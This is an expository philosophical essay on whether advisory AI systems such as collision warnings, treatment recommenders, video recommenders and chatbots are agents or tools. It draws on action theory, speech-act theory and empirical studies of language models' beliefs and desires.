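# Are advisory AI systems agents or tools?

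## What is an advisory AI system, and what is at stake in calling it an agent or a tool?

An advisory AI system, or AI adviser, gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves that person to decide and act. Examples include collision warnings in cars, programs that suggest treatments to doctors, feeds that pick the next video, and chatbots when people ask them for advice. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, add voice assistants and automated financial advisers, and suggest viewing the whole group as the next step from familiar tools like GPS.

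Philosophers disagree about whether advisory AI systems are agents or tools. A tool gets its purpose from the people who make or use it and does nothing on its own account. An agent can act, rather than merely being something that things happen to or through. A hammer is clearly a tool and a surgeon is clearly an agent, but AI advisers are harder to classify. An AI adviser may sift evidence that its user never sees and arrive at a suggestion that neither the user nor its makers had thought of, yet the suggestion has no effect unless a person acts on it. In *The Social Role of AI Advisers*, a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, Longin (2023) argued that these systems are more than tools but less than human agents. Some philosophers hold that they are simply tools, and others that they already meet a modest standard of agency.

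### What makes a system advisory

Whether a system counts as advisory depends on what it is for and what people do with its output, not on how engineers built it. An advisory system can be a few fixed rules or a very large neural network.

Longin separates two modes of advice, informing and recommending. A system informs when it supplies only an analysis, a probability or a forecast. It recommends when its output names an action, such as turning left or giving a patient a certain drug. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, mention an algorithm that puts the probability of pneumonia at 70%. A doctor can treat that figure as evidence, alongside the X-ray and the cough. A recommendation to start antibiotics, by contrast, already contains a judgement about how the risk of treating compares with the risk of waiting.

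This distinction concerns the content of the output, which is a poor guide to how strongly the output influences what people do. For example, a collision warning only gives information, but a driver who receives it half a second before impact can do little with it except brake.

The line between advising and doing matters more for the question of agency. Longin, borrowing from behavioural science, contrasts an adviser with a partner, a system that takes part in the action and works with the user towards a goal. In his example of a car, an adviser can only warn the driver of an accident, while a partner can take control and brake. A delegate does the job alone. A shop owner who hands online pricing to an algorithm names the result she wants and may never learn how the algorithm gets it. That distance can affect conduct. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*,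 Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues (2025) reported that delegating to AI can lead to more dishonesty.

Real cars combine these roles. In its rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US road safety regulator NHTSA recounts that Congress wanted every new passenger vehicle to alert the driver when a collision is imminent and to brake automatically if the driver fails to. When it gives the alert, the car is an adviser. NHTSA also describes systems that add force when the driver is already braking, which is partnership in the ordinary sense. Braking for a driver who has done nothing looks more like standing in for her, although Longin counts it as partnership too. So the three roles mark stages of an interaction at least as much as types of machine.

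The advice in question is also external, meaning it reaches the user as a separate message that she can notice and doubt. Longin calls this loose coupling, in contrast to tight coupling, where the machine's processing becomes part of the user's own perception, as with augmented reality or devices that extend the senses.

### Four cases

The simplest advisory system is a collision warning without automatic braking. It uses sensor readings of the road ahead to trigger a sound and a dashboard light. The driver decides whether to brake, swerve or carry on.

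The second case is a program that recommends a cancer treatment. Suppose either surgery or radiotherapy could treat a patient's tumour. The program takes in scans, laboratory values, the patient's history and published guidelines, and it ranks surgery above radiotherapy. The doctor decides, ideally with the patient, who may dread the side effects of surgery more than the ranking reflects. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe a similar hypothetical system for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. It checks guidelines, kidney function and bleeding risk, then lists the options in order of suitability. A clinician must approve any recommendation before it reaches the patient.

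American regulation also puts the human decision at the centre of this case. The Food and Drug Administration set out its current approach in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in January 2026. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), lists the statutory criteria behind that guidance. One is that the software should enable a health professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. This criterion concerns intended use, and in practice a tired doctor may still accept a recommendation without checking its basis.

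A video recommender takes in records of what a viewer and many other people have watched, skipped and finished, and produces a ranked row of videos. The viewer decides by clicking or, where the platform plays the next video automatically, by doing nothing. With autoplay on, doing nothing counts as consent, so the system has moved some way from advising towards acting. Unusually for an advisory system, the viewer never asked for advice and may not think of the row of videos as advice.

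A chatbot adviser takes in a question, the conversation so far and perhaps an uploaded test result. It responds with prose that may explain a diagnosis, set out options or tell the user to leave her boyfriend. The user then decides what to do, usually without a professional involved. Such use is now common. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is advice in the strictest sense. Emotional support is a less common use. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), one in ten reported using chatbots for it.

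### A role, and the machine that fills it

Advising is one use of an AI system, and the same system can have others. In 2026 a company can put one language model behind a chat window, where it answers questions, and also in a product that searches files, fills in forms and sends messages. Dinc and Ardic describe a shift from advising to acting in medicine. Older decision-support programs stopped at a warning or a recommendation, while newer ones can break a clinical goal into steps, query patient records, run calculations and draft reports, with human approval for the most important steps. Dinc and Ardic call the distinction between recommendation and execution critical, and they want clinicians to make the final decisions. But that distinction can depend entirely on the software around the model, which determines what other programs the model can operate and which steps need human approval.

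It is hard to give a single verdict on advisory systems because the answer may depend on how a model is deployed. If agency depends on a system's internal structure, connecting a model to a calendar cannot make it an agent. If agency depends on what a system does in its surroundings, the connection might make it one, and the same model could be an agent when it books appointments for a clinic and a tool when it only answers questions in a chat window.

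The AI industry and philosophers use the word "agent" differently, so a product sold as an "AI agent" may not be one in the philosophical sense. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium where the McGill University researcher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre compared the two uses. Computer scientists typically mean a system that performs goal-directed tasks using external tools, reasoning and up-to-date information. Philosophers also expect self-direction, the pursuit of one's own ends, and Cossette-Lefebvre argued that current systems lack it because people assign them their goals. At the same meeting, the philosopher Jeff Sebo cautioned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whose goals are also shaped in large part by biology and upbringing. His point shows that a goal can be one's own even if it has an outside origin, but it doesn't explain what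 makes it one's own.

### Action, autonomy and responsibility

Three everyday words carry most of the argument, and each of them is ambiguous or easy to stretch.

Not all behaviour is action. If a woman's arm shoots out across a table because she is reaching for a glass of water, she has acted. If a tremor moves her arm, the movement is behaviour but not action. On what Longin calls the standard account, which he draws from the philosophers Donald Davidson and Michael Bratman, the difference lies in the intentional states behind the movement, which are mental states about something, such as beliefs, desires or intentions. The chime of a collision warning is behaviour, as is the whistle of a kettle. It is an open question whether the chime is also an action, and the answer may be different for a chatbot's three paragraphs on whether to see a doctor.

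Autonomy has an engineering sense and a philosophical one. Operational autonomy is the ability to run without step-by-step human intervention, while self-governance is directing oneself by aims or principles that one endorses. Longin illustrates self-governance with someone who wants a piece of cake, also wants to abstain out of concern about her weight, and can take sides between these desires. The collision warning has more operational autonomy than a typical chatbot, because it monitors the road for hours without instruction, while the chatbot produces nothing until somebody types. This doesn't make the warning more self-governing. Manufacturers who describe a product as autonomous nearly always mean that it has operational autonomy.

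Responsibility comes in at least three forms. Ice on a road can be causally responsible for a crash, but it isn't morally responsible, because it isn't a fit target of praise or blame. Legal responsibility means having to answer under the law, and it can differ from moral responsibility. As Longin notes, a child under 14 bears no criminal liability under German law, yet her parents may reasonably blame a thirteen-year-old who sets fire to a shed on purpose. Conversely, an employer may owe damages for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong. AI advisers can clearly be causally responsible. If the doctor would have chosen radiotherapy without the program's ranking, the ranking helped cause the operation, but that doesn't settle whether the program can be blamed.

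The label matters for blame because, on the usual view, which Longin shares, only agents can be morally responsible for what they do. Suppose the patient has the operation and it turns out to have been the wrong choice. Gundersen and Bærøe, discussing a misdiagnosis that rests on faulty AI output, list the candidates for blame: the doctor, the institution that adopted the method, the computer scientists who designed the algorithm, "or the algorithm itself". If the program is a tool, it cannot be responsible, and any blame must fall on people. That may be hard on the doctor, because, as Gundersen and Bærøe point out, a doctor who cannot follow how an opaque system reached its output will struggle to give patients a proper account of the decision. If the program is an agent, it remains a candidate, and the hospital and the designers can try to shift blame onto it.

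Calling something an agent doesn't make it blameworthy. A toddler who pulls a cat's tail has acted, but she isn't to blame. Agency is at most a necessary condition for blame, and people don't apply that condition reliably. In Longin's own experiments, participants gave an AI warning system a share of the responsibility while also classing it as a tool. According to Facal's report, Cossette-Lefebvre worried that talk of AI agents encourages people to see human qualities in the systems and so confuses their judgements about responsibility and trust.

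Longin describes the philosophical difficulty as two pressures on the concept of agency. The top-down pressure is to loosen the human-like, or narrow, account, under which acting means behaving in a way that one's own intentional states cause or explain. This account excludes AI systems that behave much as agents do. The bottom-up pressure is to tighten the minimal, or broad, account, under which an agent is any distinct system that regulates its exchange with its surroundings by a norm or goal, whether or not it has a mind. This account includes AI advisers, but also simple organisms, and it puts very different machines into one class. Longin considers neither the collision warning nor the chatbot an agent by the narrow standard. Both count as agents by the broad one, which he finds too coarse to capture the differences between them.

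## Does it act and govern itself as a human agent does?

Philosophers developed the human-like account of agency to explain what people do, not to classify machines. One part, on action, explains which of the things a person's body does count as things she does. The other, on self-governance, explains when a person's aims are really her own. A creature might act without governing itself, so an AI adviser could meet the conditions for action but not those for self-governance.

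### What turns behaviour into action

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that an action is an event, and that it is an action because the agent's own mental states caused it. These states are a "pro attitude", Davidson's term for wanting or valuing something, and a belief that behaving in a certain way will serve it. *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (Powers, 2013) gives the example of Smith, who embraces Jones because he wants to seem warm and believes that an embrace will make him seem so. Together, this desire and belief are Smith's reason for the embrace and also its cause. If Smith had tripped and fallen into Jones's arms, it might have looked much the same, but he would not have embraced anyone.

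The states must also cause the behaviour in the right way. Davidson's own problem case is a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought that he could let go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the very movement that would satisfy the desire, but he didn't let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is. Powers applies a similar restriction to machines. If an electrical surge flips a computer's circuits and somebody dies, the computer has not acted, whatever commands it had stored.

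In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action can be intentional under some descriptions and not others. With one movement, a driver presses the brake pedal, slows the car, wears down the brake pads and wakes the baby in the back seat. Anscombe's test for which of these she does intentionally is whether the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. If asked why she is slowing down, the driver can answer that there is a cyclist ahead. If asked why she is waking the baby, she will say she didn't know she was, so the question doesn't apply.

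Anscombe also held that agents know what they are doing without observing themselves, which she called practical knowledge. *Conceptualizing Agency* (Zhang and Varshney, 2025) gives the example of a man sketching a robot. He knows what he is drawing, and why, without having to watch his hand and work it out as a stranger would. On the reading that the paper adopts, a person acts intentionally only if she knows what she is doing and can explain why, both without observing herself.

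Michael Bratman added intentions to beliefs and desires as a separate kind of state. Longin gives two reasons for needing them. People have limited time and attention, so at some point they must stop weighing options and settle on one. They also have to plan. Once a doctor intends to operate on Monday, she stops comparing surgery with radiotherapy unless something new turns up, and she forms further intentions about booking a theatre and telling the patient to fast. Her intentions have to fit with one another and with her beliefs, and she has to keep track of whether she has carried them out. Her desires don't have to meet these requirements. She can want to operate on Monday and also want to be on holiday that day, but she can't sensibly intend both.

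### What makes a will one's own

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory explains self-governance through desires about desires. In the example of the cake, wanting to eat it is a first-order desire. Wanting not to give in to that desire is a second-order desire, because its object is another desire. A person governs herself when the desire that moves her to act is the one she wants to be moved by. If she wants to resist the cake but eats it anyway, she acts intentionally but doesn't govern herself, because she is moved by a desire she wanted to resist. Frankfurt's own example is a drug addict who hates his craving but still takes the drug. He called a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it to act a "wanton", and he counted animals and very young children as wantons.

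Kant set a higher standard for autonomy. For him, an autonomous being gives itself the law it acts on, and its reason can overrule its inclinations. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts such a being with an automaton, which moves by itself but follows rules that someone else has put into it. Spiegel notes that the two words share a Greek root, but "autonomy" contains the word for law, while "automaton" refers to movement.

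### The argument against AI agency

For AI advisers, the human-like account leads to a short argument:

1. An agent must have intentional states that cause its behaviour.
2. Advisory AI systems have no intentional states.
3. So advisory AI systems are not agents.

A system that fails the argument's test doesn't meet even the least demanding part of the account, which requires neither plans of Bratman's kind nor second-order desires.

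The collision warning system fails this test. It measures the distance to the car ahead and how fast the gap is closing, estimates the time to impact, and sounds a chime when the estimate falls below a threshold. The distance reading might count as a belief, since it is about the road and can be wrong, but nothing in the system functions as a desire. A driver who wants to warn a passenger will shout if the radio drowns out her first attempt, and will try something else if shouting fails. The warning system chimes at the threshold whether or not anyone hears. To explain why it chimed, we would cite either the sensors or what the engineers wanted.

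The chatbot is a harder case. Suppose a woman tells it that her chest has felt tight for three days, and it tells her to see a doctor today. If she asks why, it replies that such tightness can be a sign of heart trouble and that waiting is risky. This is the kind of answer Anscombe's question calls for. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing?* that we would take a human who gave such responses to be acting intentionally, out of a wish to cooperate and a belief that the responses did so. On the argument above, the chatbot's output does look like this, but there are no beliefs or wishes behind it.

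Zhang and Varshney hold that an AI system's explanations only simulate giving reasons, because giving reasons requires two conscious beings who recognise each other as such. Their argument therefore depends on AI systems lacking consciousness, which they assume without argument. Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge supports a narrower doubt. When a chatbot explains its advice, it generates the explanation from the conversation so far, including the advice itself. A stranger reading the transcript could produce a similar explanation. Unless the chatbot has some further access to what led it to the advice, its explanation is closer to an observer's than to an agent's.

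### Could a machine have reasons of its own?

Powers argues against ruling this out. He distinguishes external from internal intentional states. An external state is about something but exists outside any mind, like a sentence, a map or a warning on a screen. Powers counts every designed object here. A shovel's handle, for example, is "about" the human hand in the sense that a badly designed handle misrepresents the hand. An internal state is a belief, desire or plan that belongs to the thing itself. The light on the dashboard has external intentionality because engineers gave it a meaning. Powers requires internal states for agency, since otherwise the reasons for the behaviour would be somebody else's.

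Critics object that anyone who opens up a computer finds hardware, software and electrical states, but no reasons. Powers thinks they are looking for reasons among the wrong sort of things, because nobody finds a reason by looking inside a brain either. He imagines scientists scanning the brain of a man who has been behaving oddly and telling him that the scan explains his behaviour. Even a perfect scan wouldn't give the man's reasons, which he would state in terms of what he believed, wanted and planned. If human reasons depend on the brain without being identical to anything a scanner detects, a computer's reasons could depend on its circuits in the same way. Powers also can't think of any evidence someone could have that a computer's internal states mean nothing to it.

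This answers the critics, but it proves little about any actual machine, because one could just as well demand evidence that a thermostat's states mean nothing to it. Powers claims only that computers can be agents in principle, and perhaps will be soon. To support this, he argues that intentional states don't require consciousness, because a book contains them and isn't conscious. But a book's contents are external by his own definition, so the example can't show that something could have internal states without being conscious.

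Longin reports Powers's case, including the point that we have no access to other people's mental states beyond what they tell us, but he doesn't rebut it. His closest response is that a system's human developer determines its appearance of having intentional states, and he says this only about external states. He still concludes that AI systems lack intentional mental states. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the lack of proof that they have them.

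### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to approach the question without examining a system's internal workings. He called it taking the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as rational, working out what it should believe in its situation and what it should want, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. If such predictions reliably succeed, Dennett calls the thing an intentional system. He contrasts this method with predicting from physics or from knowledge of the thing's design. His standard example is a chess computer. An opponent can't anticipate its moves by tracing its circuits, but can anticipate many of them by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board.

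The stance works for the collision warning but adds nothing, because anyone who knows the threshold can predict the chime at least as well as someone who says that the system believes a crash is near and wants the driver to know. But nobody can work out the chatbot's reply to the woman with chest tightness from its numerical weights, or from the mere fact that engineers trained it to predict text. Assuming that it knows some medicine and wants to help works much better.

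Writers disagree about what this success proves. Powers treats the stance as merely a practical way of interpreting computers, and he wants states that really are the computer's reasons. Others accept interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They think this view is useful in cases where a language model coins a new name for a new thing. No human author has settled what the name refers to, so the model can't simply have inherited the reference from its training text, but it could have fixed the reference if it had intentions of its own.

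If interpretationism is correct, chatbots probably have some intentional states. But Lederman and Mahowald stress that the view allows even very simple creatures to have such states, and that it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. A chatbot could therefore have beliefs and desires in this sense while lacking most of what people associate with having a mind. Spiegel also notes that Dennett doesn't think being an intentional system is enough to make something a moral agent.

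### What the evidence from language models supports

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines actual models and makes a case for mental states in chatbots. It argues that a system with beliefs and desires needs both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act on them.

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It was never given the rules or shown a board, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all, yet its moves were nearly always legal. The researchers trained separate programs, called probes, to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black,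 white or empty, with an error rate of just 1.7%, so the model's internal activity carried information about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite other studies as evidence that language models' outputs depend on such internal states. This matters because, on Davidson's account, a belief has to help cause the behaviour.

They are much less sure about dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing a goal is the best explanation of them, and they find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive. They contrast their approach with that of the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argued in 2025 that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. That argument would settle the matter for every chatbot adviser, but a sceptic will reply that a system only answers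 or suggests, in the full sense, if it already has beliefs and desires.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) reports an experiment that bears directly on desires. It starts from a common way of finding out what language models value, which is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and build a ranking from its choices. The rankings are coherent. For example, models prefer saving more lives to saving fewer, and elephants to cockroaches. But a desire in Davidson's sense must also move its owner to act, and not only shape its answers to questions.

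To test this, the researchers told seven models that they were competing in a writing contest and that doing well would bring about an outcome taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. The tasks were persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. A panel of three AI judges compared the results, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts. No model wrote reliably better on any task for an outcome that it had said it preferred. *Do LLMs Have Desires*, the researchers' own summary, notes that even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than having nothing at stake.

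Telling the models to try harder improved their writing on all four tasks, so the null result can't be explained by their already writing as well as they could. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length and rarity of vocabulary. Telling the models to try harder moved 88.1% of these features in the direction that the judges favoured. Preferred outcomes moved 52.5% of them that way, about what chance would produce.

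This is good evidence that the rankings don't describe what drives the models, but weaker evidence that nothing drives them. The models wrote better when asked to, as one would expect if they had something like a desire to do as they are told. They also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, such as bioweapons research, which in a person we would call reluctance. This may instead be a habit left over from safety training, but a motive can also start as a trained habit. The researchers don't claim to have proved that the models lack desires, but they think that should be the default assumption until there is evidence against it. They expect tests on the most advanced models to need careful prompts, because a model may realise that the stakes are fake.

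Philosophers also disagree about what kind of evidence could settle the question. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs, desires or intentions inside a model are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. In Othello-GPT, for example, the probes show that information about the board is present, but whether the model believes that a square is black depends on what it does with that information across many situations. The writing contest used behaviour in this way to test for desires.

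Other philosophers start from the premise that models lack intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. On this view, the sentence telling the woman to see a doctor today has no literal meaning as the chatbot's output, even if she reads it correctly and it saves her life. Many people will find that hard to accept, but they can reject it without crediting the chatbot with intentions. They can deny that meaning depends on intentions, since words might keep their English meaning whoever or whatever produces them.

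The claim that no advisory AI system has intentional states is too strong. There is good evidence that language models have something like beliefs, but only mixed evidence that they have anything like desires. Davidson's account requires both, so the case against the chatbot's agency depends mostly on whether it has desires. A treatment recommender that applies fixed rules to a patient's data belongs with the collision warning, while one that runs on a language model raises the same uncertainties as the chatbot.

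Suppose the video recommender's makers trained it to maximise the time people spend watching. To show that it wants people to keep watching, one would have to find a state in the system itself that represents more watching as the goal and guides its choices accordingly. The training target is not enough, because it is a fact about how the system came to be as it is. Evolution, for example, shaped human beings to reproduce, yet many of them have no wish to.

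### Dogs, infants and the threshold for action

The other way to resist the argument is to deny that agency requires intentional states of the human kind. The usual counterexamples are animals and infants. A dog that scratches at the door to be let out seems to be acting, and so does a baby who reaches for a rattle. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* classes both dogs and people as natural agents and contrasts them with trees, which grow leaves without performing any act. Yet a dog doesn't plan its day, can't state its reasons, and presumably doesn't evaluate its own desires.

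How serious this problem is depends on how much the account demands. In *Structural Ethics*, Brey (2014) summarises the standard view as holding that actions depend on capacities for rational thought and self-interested judgement. If rational thought requires the ability to reflect on reasons, the dog and the baby don't act. Longin accepts this for infants, saying that they can't perform intentional actions but develop the capacity as they grow. That is hard to defend when a baby pushes a cushion aside to get at the rattle behind it.

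Defenders of the human-like account have a better reply if they separate its parts. A dog can want to go out and believe that scratching will get the door open. Davidson's basic pattern requires only that kind of desire and belief. Bratman's plans and Frankfurt's second-order desires describe more sophisticated forms of agency built on it. Powers, for example, supposes that small children have intentional states, though he denies that they are moral agents. Anscombe thought that animals can have intentions though they cannot express them. On this reading, the dog and the baby are agents because they have simple intentional states, so they are not counterexamples to the claim that agency requires such states.

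Davidson himself held the stricter view that only creatures with language have beliefs, so talk of what a dog believes is just a convenient way to describe its behaviour. This view is awkward to use against AI advisers, because it excludes dogs for lacking language, and chatbots excel at language. Davidson thought language was necessary but not sufficient for thought, so he could still have denied that a chatbot has beliefs, but he would have needed another reason.

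The threshold for agency can also be set too low. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier (2023) argues that the word "agent" is useful because it separates things that can have something be "up to" them from things that events merely happen to. If every system that affects its surroundings counts as an agent, the word means no more than "cause".

These replies weaken the top-down pressure to loosen the human-like account. The collision warning is hardly any reason to loosen it, because it doesn't behave much like an agent. The chatbot is a stronger reason, but only if it lacks intentional states. If it has simple beliefs and desires, as the dog does, it already counts as an agent on the human-like account, which then doesn't need to change. The case for loosening is strongest for a system that plainly has no such states but still behaves as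 flexibly as an agent. It isn't clear that any such system exists, because flexible behaviour is itself the main evidence for the states. Philosophers who drop mental states from the definition of an agent altogether, as Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders did in 2004, therefore need a further reason.

### Running alone is not self-governance

Simple beliefs and desires would make a chatbot an agent in Davidson's sense, but they wouldn't make it self-governing. Nor would greater operational autonomy, as a scheme for grading AI agents helps to show. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design a system to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role that is left to the user:

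| Level | Role of the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | Operator |
| 2 | Collaborator |
| 3 | Consultant |
| 4 | Approver |
| 5 | Observer |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a user who wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, she plans and does the research herself, while the system suggests search terms and summarises reports when she asks. At level 2, the system drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. At level 3, the system plans and carries out the research and consults her about her preferences. She can comment on its work but can't take it over. By level 5, she only watches the system work.

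Most advisory systems sit at or near level 1, since the user makes the decisions and carries them out. But in this example the model, tools and request are the same at every level, and only the developers' choice about when to involve the user changes. Feng and colleagues' central point is that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the system is. They also distinguish autonomy from agency. In their terms, a program that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. The collision warning similarly has little agency but a lot of autonomy.

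None of this involves self-governance. At level 5 the system is still answering the user's question about the economy, and the scheme doesn't require it to endorse that question as worth answering. Conversely, people often govern themselves while having little operational autonomy. A junior surgeon who needs approval for every step can still ask herself whether she wants to be a surgeon, and resign. Feng and colleagues don't claim that their levels measure self-governance. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, but because some people deny that machines can form true intentions, they use "intention" broadly for any impetus to act. That is sensible for software designers, but it means that a system's place on their scale is no evidence that it has intentions in Bratman's sense.

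Van Lier raises the same difficulty with laboratories that run themselves, where an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments to test them and controls the robots that carry them out. Such a system looks autonomous compared with older laboratory equipment, but the robots limit which experiments are possible, and people have often fixed in advance how the system generates hypotheses. Van Lier suggests that one could equally call this automation at a higher level, and leaves the choice open.

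*Models of Agency in AI Ethics Education* (Peris and Scantamburlo, 2025) compares a human being to an archer and an AI system to the arrow. The archer chooses the target, even though the arrow's flight may be hard to predict. People can also stop halfway through an action and ask whether the aim is still worth pursuing.

The image is too simple for a chatbot, which, unlike an arrow, can refuse a request or tell a user that she is asking the wrong question. Suppose a user presses it to confirm that her chest pain is nothing, and it declines because it has no grounds for saying so. Its tendency to be accurate has prevailed over its tendency to please her. This outwardly resembles Frankfurt's case, in which someone has conflicting desires and one of them prevails. But Frankfurt also requires the person to care which desire prevails, and a chatbot can refuse without caring if its developers have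 trained it to put accuracy before pleasing the user.

If Sebo is right about human goals, the outside origin of these priorities doesn't disqualify the chatbot. The more relevant difference is that people can later change their own priorities. A woman who grew up believing that she must always please others can come to reject that belief and, over the years, change herself so that she no longer acts on it. A chatbot can write a persuasive criticism of its own priorities if a user asks for one, but this usually leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next user meets the same priorities.

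## Is giving advice an action, and can a machine perform it?

A quicker argument against the agency of AI advisers is that they carry nothing out, whether or not they have minds. The treatment recommender doesn't operate on anyone, the collision warning doesn't apply the brakes, and the chatbot doesn't drive the woman with chest tightness to a hospital. If acting means changing something in the world, these systems don't seem to act.

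But the same argument would apply to human advisers. A doctor who advises a patient to have surgery may not perform it, and the patient may refuse, but the doctor has still done something. The patient can ask why she gave the advice, she may come to regret giving it, and a medical board may discipline her if she gave it carelessly. Habgood-Coote (2024) points out in *Thinking Together* that when a policy goes wrong, people hold government advisers responsible first. The argument mistakenly treats the advice and the operation as one act. The surgeon performs the operation, while the doctor gives the advice, and her act is complete when she finishes speaking.

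Part of advising is leaving someone else to make the decision and carry it out, so an adviser who carries out her own advice may have stopped advising. In one of Habgood-Coote's examples, Tariq asks Hannah how to train for a marathon, and she draws up a plan that he decides to follow. She then starts phoning him early in the morning to wake him, leaving meals at his house and booking his physiotherapy. This may all be helpful, but Hannah has moved from advising Tariq to planning with him, and he could reasonably tell her to stop.

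So an AI adviser isn't disqualified as an agent just because it doesn't execute anything. That doesn't show that it is an agent, since a thermometer doesn't execute anything either. To be an agent, the adviser would have to perform the act of advising.

### What an adviser does

People use words to promise, warn, resign and apologise. Philosophers call these speech acts, and the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin made them a subject of their own with *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Speech Acts* ties them to what a speaker means. A dinner guest who looks at her watch may only want to know the time, or she may be indicating to her husband that they should leave. She means something by the look only in the second case, and she needs no words to do so. A man who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep has not made a promise,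 because he doesn't mean anything by the words.

A speaker can also use the same words to perform different acts. "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Austin called this further aspect of an utterance its force.

Searle (1975), in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, classified speech acts mainly by their point. Statements and predictions commit the speaker, more or less firmly, to something's being true, and express a belief. Orders and requests are attempts to get the hearer to do something, and express a want. Searle insisted that making a statement is as much an act as making a promise. If he is right, the fact that a system only informs does not rule out that it acts.

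Advice doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. In 1969, in a passage that Habgood-Coote quotes, Searle wrote that advising "is more like telling you what is best for you" than like requesting. His 1975 taxonomy lists advising with orders and requests, but only in the sense of advising someone *to* do something, which he separated from advising someone *that* something is so. A financial adviser who describes the state of the bond market may be giving only the second kind of advice.

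Advice is easier to distinguish from an order. Suppose a mother tells her teenage son to be home by 10:30 and not to drink more than two beers. In this family, the parents set the curfew but leave drinking up to him, so the first is an order and the second is advice. She has to take back the advice if he shows that a third beer would do no harm, but the curfew stands even if he shows that eleven o'clock would be just as good. Thomas Hobbes drew the same distinction in the seventeenth century, writing that the reason to follow counsel lies in the thing advised, while the reason to obey a command lies in the commander's will.

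An adviser therefore commits herself to there being good reasons for what she advises that don't depend on her say-so. These reasons normally concern the other person's aims. She doesn't have to want him to follow the advice. A friend can sensibly say, "I advise you to take the job in Oslo, but I don't want you to go." If she says instead, "but I don't believe you ought to take it", she undermines her own advice. This slightly helps the case that machines can give advice, because the evidence that language models have something like beliefs is better than the evidence that they have desires. Davidson's account still requires a desire behind any action, but wanting to answer the question might be enough.

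Some philosophers think that advice involves a closer relationship than this. Hinchman (2005), in *Advising as Inviting to Trust*, argues that an adviser sometimes only points out reasons the other person already has, but she can also give him a new one by inviting him to trust her. Suppose the woman with chest tightness has a sister who is a nurse, and the sister tells her to go to hospital now. On Hinchman's view, the sister's word is itself a reason to go, before she explains anything, and she offers it from a perspective of care for the woman. Trusting such advice is reasonable by default if there is evidence that the adviser's motives are not purely selfish and no good evidence that she is untrustworthy.

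This kind of trust differs from relying on an instrument. In *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* (2012), Hinchman takes up Paul Faulkner's point that a person who trusts a speaker relies on the speaker's attitude to being relied on. The nurse knows that her sister will act on what she says, and speaks with that in mind. Someone who overheard her talking about chest pain would rely on her knowledge, but not on any such attitude.

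Habgood-Coote thinks of advising as a way of deliberating together. The adviser treats the other person's problem as if they shared it, but the problem, the relevant reasons and the decision still belong to that person. The adviser need not recommend anything. Suppose Fred is thinking of moving away from a partner who wants to stay, and he goes to his friend Alex for help. Habgood-Coote counts Alex as advising Fred even if she offers no opinion or facts and only asks what the partner thinks and whether Fred has considered the different ways of handling a long-distance relationship.

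The philosopher Eric Wiland is closer to the view that advice directs people. According to Habgood-Coote, Wiland argued in 2021 that even advice in the form of a statement always recommends something indirectly, and that adviser and advisee sometimes act together when the advisee follows the advice. Habgood-Coote rejects the claim about statements because of cases like the financial adviser's, and uses Hannah's overstepping to argue that shared action is at most a fringe case of advising.

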